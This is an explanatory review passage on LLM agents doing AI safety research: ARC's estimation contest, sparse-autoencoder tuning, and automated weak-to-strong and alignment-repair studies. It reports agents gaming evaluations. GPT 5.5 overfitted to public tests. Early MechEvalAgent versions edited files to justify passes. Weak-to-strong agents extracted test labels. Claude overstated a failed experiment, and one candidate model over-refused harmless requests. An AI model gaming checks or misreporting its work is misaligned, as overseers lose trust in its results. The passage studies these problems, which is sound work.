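Before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, it had no particular benchmark for deciding whether a mechanistic estimate was good enough. ARC says it would not have discovered the details that make its version of cumulant propagation accurate if it had not refocused on beating sampling.

The same goal suits a search loop because a program can score each candidate estimator. The program can count the candidate's operations, so a slow estimator gets no unfair advantage, and it can generate endless new random networks, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The first version of ARC's contest used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, where the most compute-intensive version of ARC's own method does worse than sampling.

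But an estimator can score well without being mechanistic, either by sampling cleverly (which the contest allows) or by using constants tuned to one width and depth.

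## What the contest produced when agents wrote the estimators

Many entrants in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge left most of the research to LLM agents, which makes the contest a natural experiment in what agents produce when a safety research problem has a public score. It has no control group, because anyone could use an LLM, and we know how much the agents did mainly from what participants chose to report.

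### Two kinds of prize

ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts competitions of this kind. There were three rounds:

| Round | Dates in 2026 | Width of networks | Hidden layers | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | From 28 May | 256 | 8 | None |
| Phase 1 | 18 June to 31 July | 256 | 32 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | August to 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | $100,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives the computing budgets. In both prize rounds, an estimator could use about as many operations as it takes to run the network on 65,000 inputs. In Phase 1, its score on each network was

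$$\text{score}=\text{mean squared error}\times\max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{operations used}}{\text{budget}}\right).$$

Lower scores are better. If the error stays the same, using half the budget instead of all of it halves the score, but using less than a tenth brings no further benefit.

Most of the Phase 2 prize money was for the best scores, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offered $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that, in its judgement, most improved its understanding of the problem. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC says it is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque LLM-optimised code, but welcomes LLM-written code if someone can decipher it. It asks participants who are unsure why their code works to label their explanations as guesswork, for example by writing "the LLM gave this explanation,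 which we did not validate".

When it announced the contest, the Alignment Research Center encouraged people to use LLMs but was unsure whether it could "draw generalizable insights from strong submissions that are primarily LLM-written".

### Why sampling did well in Phase 1

In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to be versions of ARC's own cumulant propagation, combined with neural networks that took the cumulants as inputs. ARC then made the target networks four times as deep, expecting this to favour entries that analysed the weights further. But AIcrowd reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

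The most detailed account of these methods is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's LLM-assisted survey of the published write-ups. Most of its measurements are the participants' own, and it can't cover methods that nobody described.

Part of the reason for sampling's success lies in the scoring formula. Suppose that each run of the network costs c operations, that a single output has variance V, and that the budget is B. With N random inputs, the error is V/N and the cost is cN, so

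$$\text{score}=\frac{V}{N}\cdot\frac{cN}{B}=\frac{Vc}{B}.$$

The number of runs, N, cancels out of the score as long as the estimator uses at least a tenth of the budget. A participant called amalgonim pointed out that a sampler can therefore improve its score only by reducing the variance or by making each run use less of the budget.

An estimator that calculates its answer from the weights usually takes little compute, but it has an approximation error that more compute may not reduce. The forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* compares a basic estimator of this kind with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. The estimator's squared error was 0.11 times that of sampling for networks of the size used in the warm-up, 1.04 times for the Phase 1 size and 0.12 times for the Phase 2 size.

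These figures make the analytic method look better than it would in the contest, because sampling used only 512 inputs at width 256 and 2,048 at width 1,024. A tenth of the contest budget, the smallest amount counted in the score, is enough for about 6,500 inputs. With that many, sampling would have had about a thirteenth of the analytic method's error in Phase 1, but 2.6 times its error in Phase 2. jamesrahenry found that fitted corrections make the analytic method five to ten times more accurate, which would not quite have been enough to match sampling in Phase 1.

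So the ranking of the two approaches depends heavily on the network width and depth the organisers choose. They made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower partly to give cumulant methods a better chance.

The table shows some Phase 1 results on the public test networks, in units of 10⁻⁷. The plain sampling figure is for the whole budget.

| Entry | Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
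| Plain sampling | Random inputs | 6.47 | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed directions from Kerdock codes | 2.42 | 1.55 |
| pranay212 | Similar fixed directions, with shortcuts for some neurons | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Kerdock directions, with an analytic correction | 1.89 | 0.91 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Cumulant propagation with a compressed fourth cumulant | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| Keenan Pepper | Learned rule for passing statistics from layer to layer | 150 | 19.5 |
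| ednacob | Unpublished as of 18 August | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Even the sampling entries made some use of the weights. A method from Team SOX, which other teams copied, first estimates how often each neuron will be active. A neuron that is never active outputs zero, so the program can skip it. One that is always active outputs its weighted sum unchanged, which allows other shortcuts.

These shortcuts can be risky. The participant ely2sh ran networks on 1,024 trial inputs and dropped neurons that were rarely active. Raising the cutoff from one activation to eight barely changed the error, but a cutoff of 16 doubled it, and a cutoff of 64 made it more than 50 times as large. These neurons evidently affect the average more than you would expect from how rarely they activate.

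### A fixed set of directions

The networks in the contest have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. The length and direction of a random input therefore affect the average separately. The average length has an exact formula, so the estimator only needs to average over directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses one carefully spaced set of directions for every network, because random directions leave gaps in some places and bunch together in others.

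With two inputs, the directions can be drawn on a circle. Each axis has two opposite directions, so a pair of perpendicular axes and a second pair turned by 45 degrees give eight evenly spaced directions. For a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁), the average over the whole circle is 1/π, or 0.318, and the average over the eight directions is 0.302. The error is 0.017, while eight random directions would typically be off by 0.136.

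With 256 inputs, the complete construction has 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, or 66,048 directions, counting both ways along each axis. One set is the coordinate axes, and the other 128 come from Kerdock codes, which engineers developed to correct errors in transmitted data. The sets are mutually unbiased, meaning that any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86.4 degrees.

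Two participants later proved theorems about why this works. Both theorems assume an idealised network of infinite width. ely2sh proved that, among equally weighted collections of such sets, the expected error is smallest exactly when every pair of sets is mutually unbiased. Kellen Heraty, who competed as kaileh57, proved that no fixed choice of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on the complete Kerdock set by more than 0.0233% on a standard measure of error. Heraty's proof includes a computer-checked calculation for networks with 32 layers.

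The theory also corrected an explanation that participants had relied on. The complete set gives the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five, and this seemed to be why it worked. But ely2sh discovered that the version in their own entry lacked the coordinate axes and so did not have this property. Adding the missing axes improved the result by only 0.9%, while using mutually unbiased sets instead of other arrangements reduced the error by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4. (Team Puffi measured a gain of 19% from the missing axes. jamesrahenry notes that the two figures can't both describe the same thing.)

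This is the best-understood method in the contest. Heraty's theory predicts a squared error of 2.43 × 10⁻⁷ for the complete set, and the entry, which added further shortcuts, had 2.09 × 10⁻⁷. Heraty notes that the theorem doesn't explain the entry's score, because it covers only the part without those shortcuts. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that choose different directions or weights for each network.

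But an estimator can be well understood without being mechanistic. This method still runs the network on chosen inputs, so it could easily miss rare behaviour, as random sampling does.

At least four teams independently built the complete set. They may have done so because it is the best available answer, but one participant suspects that the LLMs led them to it. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that the set is the best answer than it seems.

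### A central component that did nothing

By contrast, the estimator in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) never runs the network on any input. The paper lists the LLM Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. Like cumulant propagation, the estimator passes means, second moments and some information about third cumulants through the 32 layers. A learned component estimates how each ReLU step changes these quantities. Pepper trained the whole system on 499,000 random networks.

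The design centred on attention, a mechanism from language models that lets the calculation for one neuron use information about others. After about 90 numbered experiments, Pepper removed attention from the finished estimator. The predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure, although attention had used 61% of the billed compute. Without it, the score would have been 1.50 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.95 × 10⁻⁶.

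The component resembles an intron, except that including it worsened the score, which penalized every operation. Training still couldn't remove the component, because training only adjusts numbers. It can reduce a component's contribution to almost nothing, but it can't delete the code. Someone had to test the finished program without it. A reader who relied on the original design would have described the component as central to the method.

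Pepper also measured how much this kind of estimator could improve. Supplying the true means and covariances at every layer reduced its squared error from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. That is 4.7 times better than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic, but its score would be at most twice as good as sampling's, because using less than a tenth of the budget doesn't improve the score any further.

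Team Puffi's second entry was closer to what ARC wanted. It keeps ARC's method for the first three cumulants but uses an idea from cosmology to rebuild the fourth at each layer from at most four patterns of variation. On 30 networks, its squared error was 48% lower than that of ARC's factorised method with K = 4, with about 1/200 of the computation. Its error was still about eight times higher than that of the Kerdock directions. A judge who looked only at the scores would overlook this entry, although it may be the more useful advance for mechanistic estimation.

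### Corrections that work for no known reason

One of the simpler analytic estimators tracks only means and covariances. A participant called pscamillo found that multiplying its final answer by 0.992 reduces the squared error by about two thirds. At 32 layers, this makes it about as accurate as an estimator that also tracks third cumulants and takes 500 times as much compute. Other teams independently arrived at nearly the same number, but nobody has derived it. As with the constant in the inverse square root code, it is hard to say how the number should change for other networks until someone does.

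A participant, trim_qewas, found a reason to be careful about explaining such estimators one part at a time. trim_qewas replaced one internal quantity with its true value and measured the effect on the answer. Supplying the true variances made the result 8.5 times worse. Correcting the estimator's error at each step didn't help either, although a model could predict that error fairly well. According to trim_qewas, a tuned estimator is "a balanced system of cancelling errors". If one part is too high and another compensates, fixing only one leaves the other's error uncancelled.

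The same method can rule out whole families of ideas without building them. According to trim_qewas, even an estimator with perfect means and covariances at every layer would score 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, enough for about fifth place at the time. Any entry that only improved these estimates was therefore unlikely to win. The write-up reports ruling out 54 families of methods this way, each with about 15 minutes of computing.

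### How the agents worked and went wrong

Participants often said openly that they had done little of the work themselves. bgrubbs1984 replied to the first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* that an AI setup had done most of the work, and regretted not being able to picture the concepts well enough to contribute ideas. *Phase 1 write-up*, which covers jamesrahenry's own entry, states that Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the documents, while a person directed the research and reviewed the results.

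A participant called violeta left almost all of the research to LLMs and published a history of it. When the score suddenly improved during the warm-up, violeta was suspicious and asked a different LLM to inspect GPT 5.5's work. It found that GPT 5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. In response, violeta added rules and automatic checks against this.

In Phase 1 another LLM, Fable, began generating its own test cases. violeta couldn't tell whether they were for legitimate measurements or another way to raise the score, and banned their use for evaluation. Both problems were found because a person was paying attention. A smaller improvement from the same kind of cheating might not have prompted an inspection.

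violeta's entry includes a list of 69 research directions that failed, each with the measurement that ended it. Such a list helps a reader more than another description of the winning code would, because it shows which changes make the estimator worse. But some of the measurements were wrong as well.

The mistake concerned bias, the part of an estimator's error that remains however often one repeats and averages it. violeta's agents ran a candidate three times with different random inputs. Let b² be the squared bias and σ² the variance of a single run. The average squared error of the single runs, M₁, and the squared error of their combined average, M₃, are then

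$$M_1=b^2+\sigma^2,\qquad M_3=b^2+\tfrac{1}{3}\sigma^2,$$

which gives

$$b^2=\tfrac{3}{2}M_3-\tfrac{1}{2}M_1.$$

Three of the scripts reported M₃ as the squared bias. For a method with no bias and a variance of 3, M₃ is 1, so these scripts would report a squared bias of 1 instead of 0. At least one method failed its bias test because of this error, although the correct calculation was consistent with no bias. The raw measurements were right, which made it possible to find and fix the error. Claude wrote this part of the account and advises readers to treat any figure in the account's prose, including Claude's own, as unverified until they have recalculated it.

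Errors were common in careful projects too. Of the 396 findings that trim_qewas recorded, 113 correct earlier conclusions.

The program that counted operations also had a flaw. ARC had warned from the start that people could hack it. One participant, qi_zhang5, audited the usual operations and found no way to run uncounted computation. But another, mliston, discovered that when one array operation summed over more than 52 dimensions at once, the program counted only the multiplications and not the additions. This let an estimator use roughly twice as many inputs within its operation limit. mliston's best public score relied on this flaw, but mliston disclosed it, declared the score invalid and did not select that entry for the final evaluation.

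Published reports were as long as 82 pages, and one had a 115-page appendix. In the discussion below andrei_bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, Sharada Mohanty of AIcrowd, who was not judging the write-ups, said that LLMs had evidently written most of the text in many of them. Mohanty thought the vast majority would have been easier to review after a few more hours of human work. Cipo, who wrote Team Puffi's papers, had trouble reading the reports of 20 to 50 pages and suggested a ten-page limit.

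A page limit would save the judges time, but an LLM can still fill ten pages with plausible guesswork. ARC asked participants to say which explanations someone had tested. This addresses the guesswork more directly, provided participants know the answer and give it honestly.

### Good scores without an explanation

For much of Phase 1's final stretch, two entries were far ahead of the rest, with scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Their squared errors were hundreds of times smaller than that of plain sampling with the whole budget. They were also close to the limit of what the contest could measure, because AIcrowd computes its reference answers by averaging over a billion inputs, so even a perfect estimator would appear to have a squared error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

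Neither entrant published a method. In August, AIcrowd recalculated the public scores and both entries disappeared, while almost every other score stayed the same. One entrant reappeared with an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. jamesrahenry described the leading results as "removed, not explained". They may have exploited a flaw in the scoring, but the public record doesn't establish this.

Other participants had already tried to work out how the leading entries worked. trim_qewas concluded from one leading entry's public results that its method was deterministic, did not track moments and did not calculate the intermediate layers. The comparison in that analysis implies a score of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the entry was apparently one of those that disappeared. jamesrahenry nevertheless uses the same conclusions to narrow down how the new leader, ednacob, might have done it. If the conclusions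 came from a different and possibly invalid entry, they are not evidence about ednacob's method.

ednacob's result is still remarkable. Its squared error is about five times lower than that of the Kerdock entries, which Heraty's theorem suggests no fixed, non-negatively weighted set of that size could achieve. The survey speculates that ednacob found a way to weight the directions differently for each network. In an experiment by andrei_bulzan, weights chosen with knowledge of the right answers removed 96% of the error, and 82% of that benefit remained on outputs that had not been used to choose them. But the best weights andrei_bulzan could calculate without the answers removed only about 1%. The experiment shows that suitable weights exist, and leaves open whether ednacob or anyone else has a legitimate way to find them.

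Most of the less spectacular entries also came without a published method. amalgonim scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than amalgonim's own, nearly all without a write-up. Many of these must be repeated attempts, since a team could submit 50 times a day. Even so, the published methods are a small and unrepresentative sample. *A technique census of Phase 1* attributes the lack of write-ups to the incentives, because a competitor for a score prize gains nothing by revealing a good method, while the contribution prize requires competitors to reveal theirs.

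Some of the undocumented entries may have overfitted. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner noticed one that used the same number of operations on every private test network but varying numbers on the public ones. An organiser replied that new networks would decide the prizes but did not comment on that entry.

### Phase 2 and the results so far

Phase 2 had stricter rules. All computation had to go through the official counter, and AIcrowd added automatic checks, an agent-assisted review and, for unresolved cases, a human reviewer.

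Cumulant methods did better on the wider networks, as the organisers had hoped. *Everything we tried* describes an entry that ranked about tenth using a version of ARC's K = 3 method and a quarter of the budget. It shows where the operations go and lists 25 changes that didn't help. 504aldo published it before the deadline after giving up on reaching the top, which fits the survey's point about incentives.

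A simpler entry shows how much a reader can check when a method has a clear statistical reason behind it. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) adds 0.75 times an analytic estimate to 0.25 times a sampling estimate. Suppose the two errors are independent and the squared error of sampling is three times the analytic one, a. The blend then has a squared error of

$$0.75^2a+0.25^2(3a)=0.75a,$$

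which is 25% lower than that of the analytic estimate alone, and no other weights would do better. The write-up reports a reduction of 24.85% from its baseline. The formula also predicts when the weights will be wrong. If the networks become deeper and the analytic error grows, sampling should get more weight.

The final rankings would help to separate methods that work from methods that only suited the public tests. One participant expected AIcrowd to announce the winners on 15 November, and AIcrowd promised a report comparing the submitted methods. By early December, however, apparently no Phase 1 or Phase 2 results, contribution prizes or assessment by ARC had been published, so it is still unclear whether ARC learned anything general from the LLM-written entries.

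Even final rankings would not show how agents compare with people, because most entries mixed the work of both. *InferenceEvolve* (2026) made a more direct comparison. It used evolution to find causal estimators, which estimate the effect of something such as a medical treatment, and compared their scores with those of 58 human entries. Scores alone can show which estimators perform better, but not which are easier to understand.

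ARC has meanwhile reported on a related attempt to give AI systems a better target. A search loop can't reward an estimator for being mechanistic as long as the word has no formal definition. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had hoped to use a formal property in its place. Adding up the squared error of sampling, V/N, for every number of inputs N gives

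$$V\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\cdots\right),$$

which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose total is finite. If so, an AI system could search for estimators with a finite total and might find mechanistic ones along the way.

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The property also doesn't single out mechanistic estimators, since methods that spread their inputs evenly often have it too. For example, in skye_nygaard's tests of the Kerdock directions, the squared error fell in proportion to k⁻¹·², where k is the number of sets of axes. If that rate continued indefinitely, the total would be finite, even though the method only runs the network on well-chosen inputs.

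Hilton and colleagues still sometimes find the property useful as a target for AI systems, but they no longer prioritize this line of research. They now consider the roughly one person-year of work devoted to it a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

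## Agents that improve interpretability and training methods

Entrants in the estimation contest could check their programs against nearly exact answers. Agents have also begun to improve the other two kinds of safety tool, interpretability methods and training methods, where such answers rarely exist. Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses internally, and no test covers every situation in which a model might misbehave, so the agents must optimize substitute metrics.

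### Tuning sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the model's activity x into a long list of numbers called latents, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent zⱼ by a learned direction dⱼ and adds up the results:

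$$x\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j.$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. To find out what a latent means, researchers usually show an LLM the texts that most activate the latent and ask for a short description.

The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) replaces the language model with an artificial one that has about 16,000 known concepts. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve autoencoders on this benchmark and left it running overnight. In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result.

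The best existing design had an F1 score of 0.88. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the latents detect the true concepts, counting both misses and false alarms. Claude had raised it to 0.95 by morning, and reached 0.97 within another day with occasional hints. The average similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84, where Chanin puts the limit for an autoencoder of this size at about 0.87. Five changes produced these gains:

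| Change | Origin |
|---|---|
| Allow more active latents early in training, then reduce the number | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
| Stop the errors of intermediate groups of latents from adjusting the smaller groups inside them | An option in the code that Chanin hinted at |
| Correct the encoder's first answer once | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed inputs | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
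| Sort latents by how often they are active before grouping them | Chanin |

Chanin had never heard of the 2010 algorithm. Condensed and with shorter names, Claude's version is:

```
h = E @ x + b               # first estimate of every latent
z = top_k(h)                # keep only the largest
r = x
for step in range(n):       # n = 1 worked best
    r = r - z @ D           # subtract the reconstruction
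    h = h + 0.3 * (E @ r)   # adjust by what is left over
    z = top_k(h)
```

A small example shows why the correction helps. Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (1, 0), so only the first concept is present. An encoder that measures overlap gives the latents 1 and 0.6, although the second should be 0. Together they reconstruct (1.36, 0.48), which overshoots x. The leftover is (−0.36, −0.48), and the correction changes the latents to 0.89 and 0.42, shrinking the false one by 30% and the true one by 11%.

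Chanin found that more than three corrections made the latents track the true concepts less well, even though the reconstruction improved, and attributes this to overfitting. Another possible reason is that, on a second pass, the published pseudocode subtracts the new reconstruction from the old leftover instead of from x, so it removes two reconstructions from one input. This makes no difference when n is 1. If the code that Claude ran has the same line, the poor results with more steps may be weak evidence about the original algorithm. Chanin also doesn't fully understand why the method gets worse when training ignores the latents that the encoder discards.

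The gains have not clearly carried over to real language models. The correction seems to fail there at a strength of 0.3, and at lower strengths Chanin couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. Testing one change properly can cost more than $1,000. Chanin suspects that Claude partly overfitted to the one artificial model. Bussmann, who had run Claude agents on the same task, reported a higher F1 score of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off latents that don't help the reconstruction. Bussmann had not tested this method on real models.

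Claude also drew conclusions too confidently. After one experiment, it declared that an idea didn't work, but a bug had prevented the code from testing the idea. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) gives coding agents a broader version of the task. The agents must improve autoencoders on real language models from two families without changing the models' behaviour or relying on a small fixed set of latents. The main goal is still a better tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity, and pursuing that goal may not lead to the right directions.

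### Good scores from random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its input well has found the true concepts. They generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four leading designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

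For real language models, they built autoencoders with partly random components. One version had a random decoder that training couldn't change, and another had a random encoder. In a third version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for one design on the model Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
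|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then output "Japan" as the country Paris is in, but still output "French" as the language its people speak.

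Korznikov and colleagues also had an LLM describe latents, then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. Its predictions were correct 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the version whose decoder stayed near its random starting values.

Their conclusion that the partly random versions match the trained ones is too strong. Their main comparison takes the probing score from one random version and the editing score from another, and no single version matches the trained ones on every measure. In tests across three model layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

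The most successful "random" version can also learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. This version's encoder is also trained, and the encoder determines which texts activate a latent. The version with a random encoder is therefore the stricter test for descriptions, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

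Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that latents may be meaningful in groups even if individual ones are not. When they probed with five latents instead of one, the trained autoencoders led the best random versions by only 3% to 8%. They also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found seemingly interpretable latents in language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the metrics, not of sparse autoencoders in general. An agent's metric could address this criticism by rewarding only an autoencoder's margin over a partly random version.

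### An agent that explains features

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses agents to improve the descriptions of latents instead of the autoencoder. One part of the system searches for latents (which the paper calls features) that are more active on one group of prompts, such as Spanish text, than on others. The other part explains a chosen latent. It proposes a description, writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then scores the description on seven metrics and revises it.

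The initial description of one feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, and the revised one was about informal French in the same setting. A person can see what the first description missed and can check the new one by reading texts that activate the feature. For another feature, several unrelated descriptions did about equally well, and the system reported that the feature had no single meaning.

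The overall results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that at least one of up to four revised descriptions ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. That percentage would be lower with fewer revisions, or if the revisions' scores rose and fell together, so the experiment doesn't prove that revision is useless. Comparing the original with only the final revision would be fairer, as would giving the original method five attempts.

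### Checking agents' interpretability research

Agents can also carry out whole interpretability studies, which creates more reports than people can check. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, described in *The Story is Not the Science*, to evaluate such studies by running their code. It checks whether the plan, code and conclusions agree (coherence), whether repeating the study gives the same results (reproducibility), and whether the findings hold for new models or data (generalizability).

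They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by agents and ten by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These rates count a check as failed if any of three runs failed it, and some of the failures were as minor as a missing software package. Others undermined the conclusions:

- An agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a proposed mechanism, although the mechanism reproduced −4.2% of the model's performance.
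- One report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that the code used only the first 20 examples. The full data gave 0.72.
- An agent claimed that a set of components was important, but removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random ones.

Human reviewers found 87 problems, of which MechEvalAgent also found 67. It reported another 51 that the reviewers had missed. MechEvalAgent and the reviewers agreed on over 80% of judgements, but agreement fell to about 45% when MechEvalAgent couldn't run code. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each project, so it is uncertain how well other experts would agree.

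Early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, and occasionally changed code they were supposed to rerun exactly. Stricter instructions and file restrictions mostly prevented this. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the project, Tan (2025) acknowledged that the team didn't know how to evaluate the evaluator.

### A loss function with an unexpected dip

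Agents that search for training methods have a simpler test, because they can train a model and measure its behaviour. An early example is DiscoPOP, from *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) by Lu, Holt and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 to invent loss functions for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They trained a model with each function and gave GPT-4 the resulting score before it proposed the next.

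Let ρ measure how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, on a logarithmic scale. It starts at 0. The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a setting. With β at 0.05, the value used in the search, DiscoPOP minimises

$$\big(1-\sigma(\rho)\big)\log\!\left(1+e^{-0.05\rho}\right)+\sigma(\rho)\,e^{-0.05\rho},$$

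where σ(ρ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ρ)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The formula therefore moves from the DPO loss to an exponential one as ρ increases. This sounds like a harmless blend, but its values show otherwise:

| ρ | −10 | −2.37 | 0 | 1.44 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.974 | 0.754 | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.576 | 0.313 |
| DiscoPOP loss | 0.974 | 0.786 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.777 | 0.368 |

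The DPO loss always falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. The DiscoPOP loss rises between a dip at −2.37 and a peak at 1.44, so in that range, which includes the start of training, it pushes the model towards the rejected answer. It rises because DiscoPOP shifts from the DPO loss to the exponential loss, which is higher, and this shift raises the total faster than either loss falls.

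Lu and colleagues noticed this shape and suggested that it might help by adding randomness or acting as a curriculum. DiscoPOP also did well on tasks outside the search, despite the dip. But they found that training had trouble converging when β was very small or very large, probably because the search had used only one value of β. The formula is short enough to read in a minute, but a reader has to plot it or calculate its slope to see its most surprising property.

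### Training a strong model with a weak one's labels

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 gave agents much more freedom. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The metric was the performance gap recovered:

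$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and training on true labels gives 80% accuracy, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions for scoring on the test set, so the 0.97 partly reflects selecting what happened to score well on that set.

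The transfer tests had mixed results. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. One worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the strong model's untrained guesses were much worse. That method relies on those guesses. A method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task gained only half a point when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, which was within the noise.

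The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On coding, they ran the candidate programs to see which worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. They could also find the true labels by changing one test prediction at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions didn't stop the cheating unless the limit was extremely strict. Some of the shortcuts passed tests on harder problems from the same field, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

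### Repairing ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents couldn't see the test questions.

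The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the new model had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and scored the method by the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap scores 20%, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. This discourages methods that work on only one kind of test. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data that a model reads), the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two related benchmarks it widened the gap by 12% and closed 2% of it, respectively.

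When the agents used several benchmarks, the best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved scores on a benchmark they had never used. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, models trained with the selected methods did better than untrained models in almost every comparison. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed ideas for fixing seven failures, and the best agent method outscored the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't test or revise it, while the agent's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

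The claim that the methods largely preserve general ability is weaker. The selected models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The test for lost ability had so few questions that it would usually miss a drop of less than 11 to 13 points.

Such checks also changed the outcome of a separate experiment on a larger model. The highest-scoring candidate reached 48 on a combined safety score, but the evaluator rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best candidate that passed every check scored 22. Without the check, the search would have chosen a model that looked safer partly because it was less helpful.

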